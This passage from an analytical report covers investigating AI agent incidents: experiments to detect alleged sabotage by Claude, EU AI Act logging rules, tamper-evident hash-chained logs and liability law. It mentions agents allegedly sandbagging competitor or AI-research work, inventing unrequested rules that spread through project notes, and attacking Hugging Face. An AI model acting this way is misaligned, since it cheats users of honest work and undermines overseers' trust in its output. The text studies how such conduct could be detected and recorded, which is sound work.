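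1. Write a few hundred programming tasks with clear instructions and a measurable result. Some should concern work that Claude has allegedly sabotaged, such as training an AI model, and others should be equally difficult but unrelated to it.
2. Assign the tasks at random to Claude and to models from several other companies, with the same starting code, tools and computing time. No model should start from another's work.
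3. Remove authors' names and other signs of which model wrote the code, and put it all in the same format.
4. Give the code to auditors who don't know the purpose of the study. Ask them to list every departure from the instructions, say how much harm it did, and check whether the agent reported it.
5. Mix in projects that people have sabotaged on purpose and others with honest mistakes, to measure how often the auditors are right.

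The fifth step works like an auditing game, and would replace the invented 90% and 5% with real figures.

Two hundred tasks per model would be enough to detect a fairly large difference. If other models made a serious unreported change in 10% of tasks and Claude did so in 20%, the experiment would detect the difference about 80% of the time. It could easily miss a rare restriction, so the tasks have to concentrate on the suspected subjects. The June restriction affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, and a tester would have needed about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

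Poor results on AI research would not be enough to show sabotage, because Anthropic openly limited Fable 5.2's skills in that area. To distinguish a lack of skill from an unwillingness to use it, the researchers could give Claude the same task twice, described once as a student's exercise and once as a product that will compete with Anthropic's. A model that lacks the skill should do badly both times. If Claude does well only on the exercise, the stated purpose is affecting the quality of its work, and the poor result is much harder to call an error.

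The easiest experiment in Keeper's case is to restore the project to its state before 20 October and run the same agents many times. If they usually invent a rule about skin tone, Claude has a general tendency to do so. The company could then start a new set of runs, leaving the rule in the project's notes for half of them and deleting it for the other half. If the later agents drop the preferences only when they can read the rule, the notes caused it to spread, and Keeper could prevent that by reviewing them. Arbus similarly told users to ask Claude to review and remove the rules it had made for itself.

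A clear difference between the two descriptions would let customers show that Claude does worse work for a competitor, but they could not tell whether the cause was in the weights or in a setting that Anthropic applied while the model was running. To find out, someone would have to inspect the system that serves the model, or compare its answers with those of the same weights running elsewhere.

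## Records that others can check

Keeper decided which parts of its logs to publish, and nobody outside Anthropic could see what had happened on the servers that ran Claude. In most of the earlier cases, too, whoever judged the agent relied on records that an interested party had kept or selected. A law can require companies to keep records, and cryptography can make it hard to rewrite them unnoticed. Under the European Union's AI Act, some systems must keep logs from December 2027, but the Act's articles on logging do not require protection against rewriting.

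### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and many older web pages still give that date. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

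Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text, which divides the work as follows.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime | Whoever controls the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
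| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months | Authorities, with which the deployer must cooperate |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | No period given | The person affected, on request |

A person who has lost a job or a loan therefore gets an explanation but not the log. Authorities that obtain a log must keep it confidential and delete it once they no longer need it. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum.

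Article 12 is vague about what to record. The log must cover events that help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use and the input that produced a match. The article doesn't mention prompts, chain of thought or the version of the model, so a hiring system that recorded only times and scores might comply.

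Technical standards should eventually fill in the details, and a provider that follows the official ones can presume that it complies. But the standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for changing the Act. Until they arrive, a provider has little more than the general wording of Article 12 to work from.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it lies outside the postponed part of the Act. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. Until then, it is unclear whether anybody can use the right, and the Act does not oblige deployers to keep the logs that a good explanation would need.

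### Whether an ordinary agent counts

The furniture shop's agent is not high-risk when it tidies a customer database, because that use is not on the Act's list. It would be high-risk if the vendor sold it for sorting job applications. Many agents fall between these two cases because vendors sell them for general office work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would cover many of these. Under the draft, a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks without consistently excluding the high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising invites them. If the vendor clearly excludes hiring and the shop uses the agent for hiring anyway, the shop takes on the provider's duties. The compliance company Secure Privacy adds that a company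 cannot avoid the rules by splitting a decision among several agents, and the law firm Arthur Cox notes that involving a human does not change the classification. The guidelines are still a draft and could change, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

Most of the agents in the incidents of 2026 would have been outside these rules anyway. The Act does not apply to testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions, so it probably would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Writing software for a dating company isn't a listed use. MJ Rathbun's operator might have been exempt as a private individual. The logging duties should help people who dispute decisions about jobs, loans or benefits, but they would probably help few of the people whom agents harmed this year.

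### A rejected job application

An invented case shows how much they would help. In January 2028 the shop uses its agent to score 200 applications for a warehouse manager's job and considers only applicants with at least 70 points. Ingrid, who took two years off to care for a child, gets 61. She suspects that the agent marked her down for the gap, which would put women at a disadvantage.

The shop must tell her that it used a high-risk system. She asks for an explanation under Article 86, and the shop replies that the agent ranked the applicants and found her recent experience too limited. She can check this reply only against the shop's own record. The shop may also have copied the reason from the agent's summary, and agents can be wrong about their reasons. Article 86 requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation, but it does not require the shop to test whether the stated reason affected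 the result. EU data-protection law also entitles her to a copy of the personal data the shop holds about her, which might include her score, but that copy comes from the shop's files too.

Ingrid can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority can demand the logs and must take her complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not oblige it to decide her case. The public body that enforces equality law can obtain documents through this authority and, if they are not enough, ask it to organise technical tests of the system.

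Those tests are probably the most useful thing the Act offers her. Testers could submit her application many times both with and without the gap. If it averaged 61 points with the gap and 74 without, the gap kept her off the shortlist, whatever reason the agent gave. But the testers need the agent as it was in January, with the same model, instructions and job description. If the vendor has since changed the model and nobody recorded the old version, they will learn only how the new version behaves.

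The six-month minimum may also allow a log to be deleted before an authority asks for it. Suppose the shop rejects Ingrid on 10 January and explains its decision in April, which is possible because Article 86 sets no deadline. She complains in May, and the authority asks for the log in August. If the shop keeps logs only for the minimum period, it deleted this one in July. Ingrid could argue that six months was too short, because the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and disputes about hiring often take longer. But the log would already be gone, and none of these articles would have let her order the shop to preserve it.

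A court can still take missing evidence into account. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else. But it also held that a court could treat the employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. The ruling might not help Ingrid much, because deleting a log on schedule looks less suspicious than refusing to answer.

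### Which record would show the cause

Even a log that survives may not contain the right things. Ezell and colleagues work backwards from the possible causes of an incident to the records that would distinguish them. They group the causes into three kinds:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, system prompt and scaffolding.
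- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, and include the user's request, the tools and the information the agent found.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly.

The immediate cause of harm is usually a cognitive error, but system and contextual factors lead to that error, so one incident can have all three kinds of cause. Ingrid's low score has at least six possible explanations.

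| Possible cause | Kind | Record that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Training led the model to mark down career gaps | System | Training documentation, and access to the same model for reruns |
| The vendor's system prompt favours continuous employment | System | The system prompt as it stood that day |
| The scaffolding passed on only the first page of her CV | System | The inputs and outputs of each component |
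| The shop asked for "recent experience" without defining it | Contextual | The employee's request |
| The tool that reads PDF files failed | Contextual | The tool's version, output and error messages |
| The agent had the whole CV but overlooked a relevant job | Cognitive | The model's complete input, chain of thought and output |

A log with only times and scores fits all six. To tell them apart, an investigator needs records from the shop, the vendor and the model's developer, and Article 12 doesn't clearly require most of those records.

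Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report give the versions and settings needed for a rerun and identify the agent's tools, with personal details removed from any logs. Companies should keep other records in case an investigator asks for them: the full inputs and outputs of every component, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Ordinary activity logs omit some of this information. For example, browser screenshots may not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

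In their scheme, chain of thought can help identify all three kinds of cause, and access to the model is mainly useful for reconstructing the incident. The scheme probably gives reconstruction too little weight, since rerunning the models did the most to correct Anthropic's first diagnosis of Claude's attacks. An investigator could use the chain of thought to decide which explanations to test, then test them on the same version of the model.

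### A log with three entries

Suppose the shop's log does record why Ingrid lost points, and the shop would rather it didn't. If the log were tamper-evident, others could detect a later change to that entry. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code.

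Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || record_i)

The two bars mean that the texts are joined together, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. With invented four-character codes, Ingrid's log might look like this:

| Entry | Record | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens application 117 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Agent deducts 13 points for career gap | b27c |
| 3 | Agent rejects application 117 | 81e0 |

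The shop now changes entry 2 to "deducts 13 points for missing licence". Anyone with the log can recompute the hashes, but whether this reveals the change depends on how thoroughly the shop has hidden it.

| What the shop changes | Hashes now in the log | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| The words of entry 2 | 3f9a, b27c, 81e0 | Entry 2 gives c05d, not b27c |
| The words and the second hash | 3f9a, c05d, 81e0 | Entry 3 gives 6e14, not 81e0 |
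| The words and both later hashes | 3f9a, c05d, 6e14 | Nothing wrong |

In the last row, the shop has rebuilt the chain, which takes a computer almost no time. To detect this, somebody outside the shop has to hold the original final hash, 81e0. The rebuilt log ends in 6e14, and the shop can't feasibly invent a different history that ends in 81e0. The outsider could be a regulator or a commercial service. It could even be Ingrid, if the shop had to print the hash in its rejection letter. She couldn't learn anything about the log's contents from the hash, but an authority that later obtained the log could compare its final hash with the one in her letter.

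The protection starts only when the shop sends the hash to an outsider. If it does so at midnight each day, it can still rewrite that afternoon's entries until then.

A chain also can't show that the log was complete or true when it was written. If the agent had never recorded the deduction, entries 1 and 3 would still form a valid chain. If it had written "missing licence" at the time, the chain would protect that false reason just as it would a true one. Hashing would have preserved the false tool outputs in the Hugging Face transcripts, and it would not have recovered the short posts that DseWiki never saved.

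Those faults need other remedies, such as having the component that passes on the agent's tool calls write the log, so that the agent does not choose what goes into it. Another party's records can also expose omissions. If the company that supplies the PDF reader counted 200 requests that morning and the shop's log contains 199, somebody should look for the missing one.

### A proposed format for agent records

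*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such logs. It is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Companies have no obligation to follow these drafts, and each is valid for at most six months. This one, dated 29 March 2026, expired on 29 September.

Every record in Sharif's format would contain the time, the agent's identity and software version, the session, the kind of action and its outcome, and the hash of the previous record. Actions include tool calls, decisions, errors and handing work to another agent. If a crash interrupts the log, the agent must record the gap when it resumes, which makes accidental gaps visible as long as the agent follows the rule.

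Agents can also sign their records with a secret key. This helps show which agent wrote a record, but if the shop holds the key, it can alter the log and sign it again, so an outsider still needs to hold the latest hash.

Sharif's format leaves out too much for anyone to work out why an agent acted, and is better suited to checking evidence that somebody else has kept. The name of the language model is optional, although nobody can rerun an agent without knowing it. The format stores hashes of prompts, tool inputs and chain of thought instead of the originals. If someone produces a copy of Ingrid's CV, its hash can confirm that the agent received that version, but nobody can recover a lost CV from a hash.

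The draft also overstates the law's requirements. It gives the old starting date of August 2026 and wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards.

### Privacy and cost

Sharif has a serious reason for leaving out the raw text, which is to protect privacy. A full record of the shop's hiring would contain 200 people's CVs and perhaps remarks about their health or families. Keeping all of it so that one applicant can dispute her score would put the other 199 at risk if it leaked.

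Hashing a short value doesn't always hide it, because someone can guess the value. A person who has the hash of a score from 0 to 100 can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a random string to the score before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

The format lets a company honour a person's right to erasure by deleting a record's contents and leaving a marker in the chain. Outsiders can then see that something is missing but not what it was, and a company might delete an embarrassing record and claim that someone had requested its erasure. Requiring a dated note of who asked for the deletion and why would be safer.

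Storing an agent's records is cheap for a small business. An agent that reads and writes a million tokens a day produces roughly 4 megabytes of text, or about 730 megabytes in six months, which fits on a phone. A developer with a million such customers would need about 730 terabytes for the same period. A large company could afford that, although screenshots would take far more space, and securing and searching the archive would probably cost more than the disks.

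Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a short period by default, and for longer if an investigation begins or the agent does riskier work, such as handling money. Hiring seems to count as riskier work. As a reasonable compromise, the shop could keep the full record encrypted until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and store only the hash outside the shop. It would open the record only for a dispute, and only the relevant parts.

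### Judging conduct when intent is out of reach

Even a complete and accurate log might not show what an agent was trying to do. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that legal responsibility often need not depend on the answer. Many legal rules depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind, so if AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, people could escape responsibility for harm by using them.

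Ayres and Balkin would treat the program as a risky agent working for the people who design, deploy and use it, and hold those people to objective standards. Depending on the area of law, a court might presume that they intended the foreseeable results, ask whether they took reasonable care, or make them pay regardless of fault. American defamation law requires a public figure to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This rule protects people's freedom to join public debate without fear, a freedom that a chatbot does not have. Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot that defames someone to a defective product.

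Their argument holds whether or not an AI agent can have intentions, because a court usually can't establish them. European equality law already works partly this way. A practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it. Ingrid would have to show the effect of the penalty for career gaps, but not what the agent intended.

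The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If a claimant has a plausible case and the company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume the product was defective. This presumption gives companies a strong reason to keep good records. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would help neither Ingrid nor the shop that lost 40 customer records.

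An objective standard such as reasonable care is hard to define when the technology is new and every leading developer has had similar accidents. A court that compared a company with its competitors might miss that all of them were careless. If the harm must also be foreseeable, the first victim of an unexpected behaviour may get nothing, while the second has a good claim. Liability without fault avoids both problems, but it could fall heavily on a small shop that can't inspect the model it rents. The law could reduce that burden by letting the shop recover its costs from the vendor or the developer.

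Intent also matters for punishment and trust. A company that deliberately trained a model to damage customers' work would deserve harsher treatment than one whose model was overcautious. This is a good reason not to drop intent altogether, but it concerns the intent of the people at the company. Investigators would look for that in the company's emails, training instructions and release decisions, and an agent's transcript would be only indirect evidence.

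Objective standards don't remove the need for records either. Somebody still has to show that the agent caused the harm, and a company that claims to have taken care will usually rely on its own documents.

### An agency that could preserve the evidence

Some people have therefore proposed a public body that would investigate AI failures the way existing agencies investigate plane crashes. In the 2010s the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. The transport board looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but cannot fine anyone. After a crash, the aircraft's operator has to preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders until the board takes custody of them.

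The AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office similar powers over some systems. The office can order a company to retain data and documents, provide access to its system and explain how it works. It can also inspect premises, appoint outside experts, and charge a company that refuses an inspection daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers are much stronger than the negotiated access that investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on.

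Their scope is narrow, though, and mostly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms. The shop's agent is neither, because its vendor used another company's model. The Act lists the retention order as an addition to the powers of national authorities, which suggests that the authority handling Ingrid's complaint could not issue one under the Act. The AI Office also investigates whether companies have complied with the Act, and an agent can do harm without anyone breaching it.

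Article 73 also restricts what providers of high-risk systems can do after a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. They must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the article requires only notice, so a provider could notify the authorities and then retrain the model. An investigating agency would need the power to prevent the retraining or to copy the model first.

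A copy of a model is easier to store than the wreckage of an aircraft, but a model that has broken into other companies is dangerous to keep running. An agency could require a company to keep such a model sealed, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, but with the company and the agency each holding part of the key. Investigators with good reason could then run it in isolation.

Companies would object that this puts their most valuable secrets at risk, and the agency would need better security than most public bodies have. It would also have to be selective about what it investigates, because crashes of large aircraft are rare, whereas OpenAI alone had petabytes of activity logs to review this year. A sensible rule might be to preserve evidence automatically after any serious incident and to investigate only the worst cases, or those that recur at several companies.

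The agency would also have to decide whether injured people could use its findings in court. In the United States, people claiming damages can use the factual reports of the transport board's staff but not the board's final reports, partly so that companies and witnesses will speak openly. The same division would suit AI incidents. Ingrid could use the log and the results of the reruns in court, but not the agency's opinion about why the agent marked her down, which would be used to prevent similar cases.

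The amended Act requires the European Commission to report by 2 August 2031 on how enforcement is working, including whether a new EU agency is needed.
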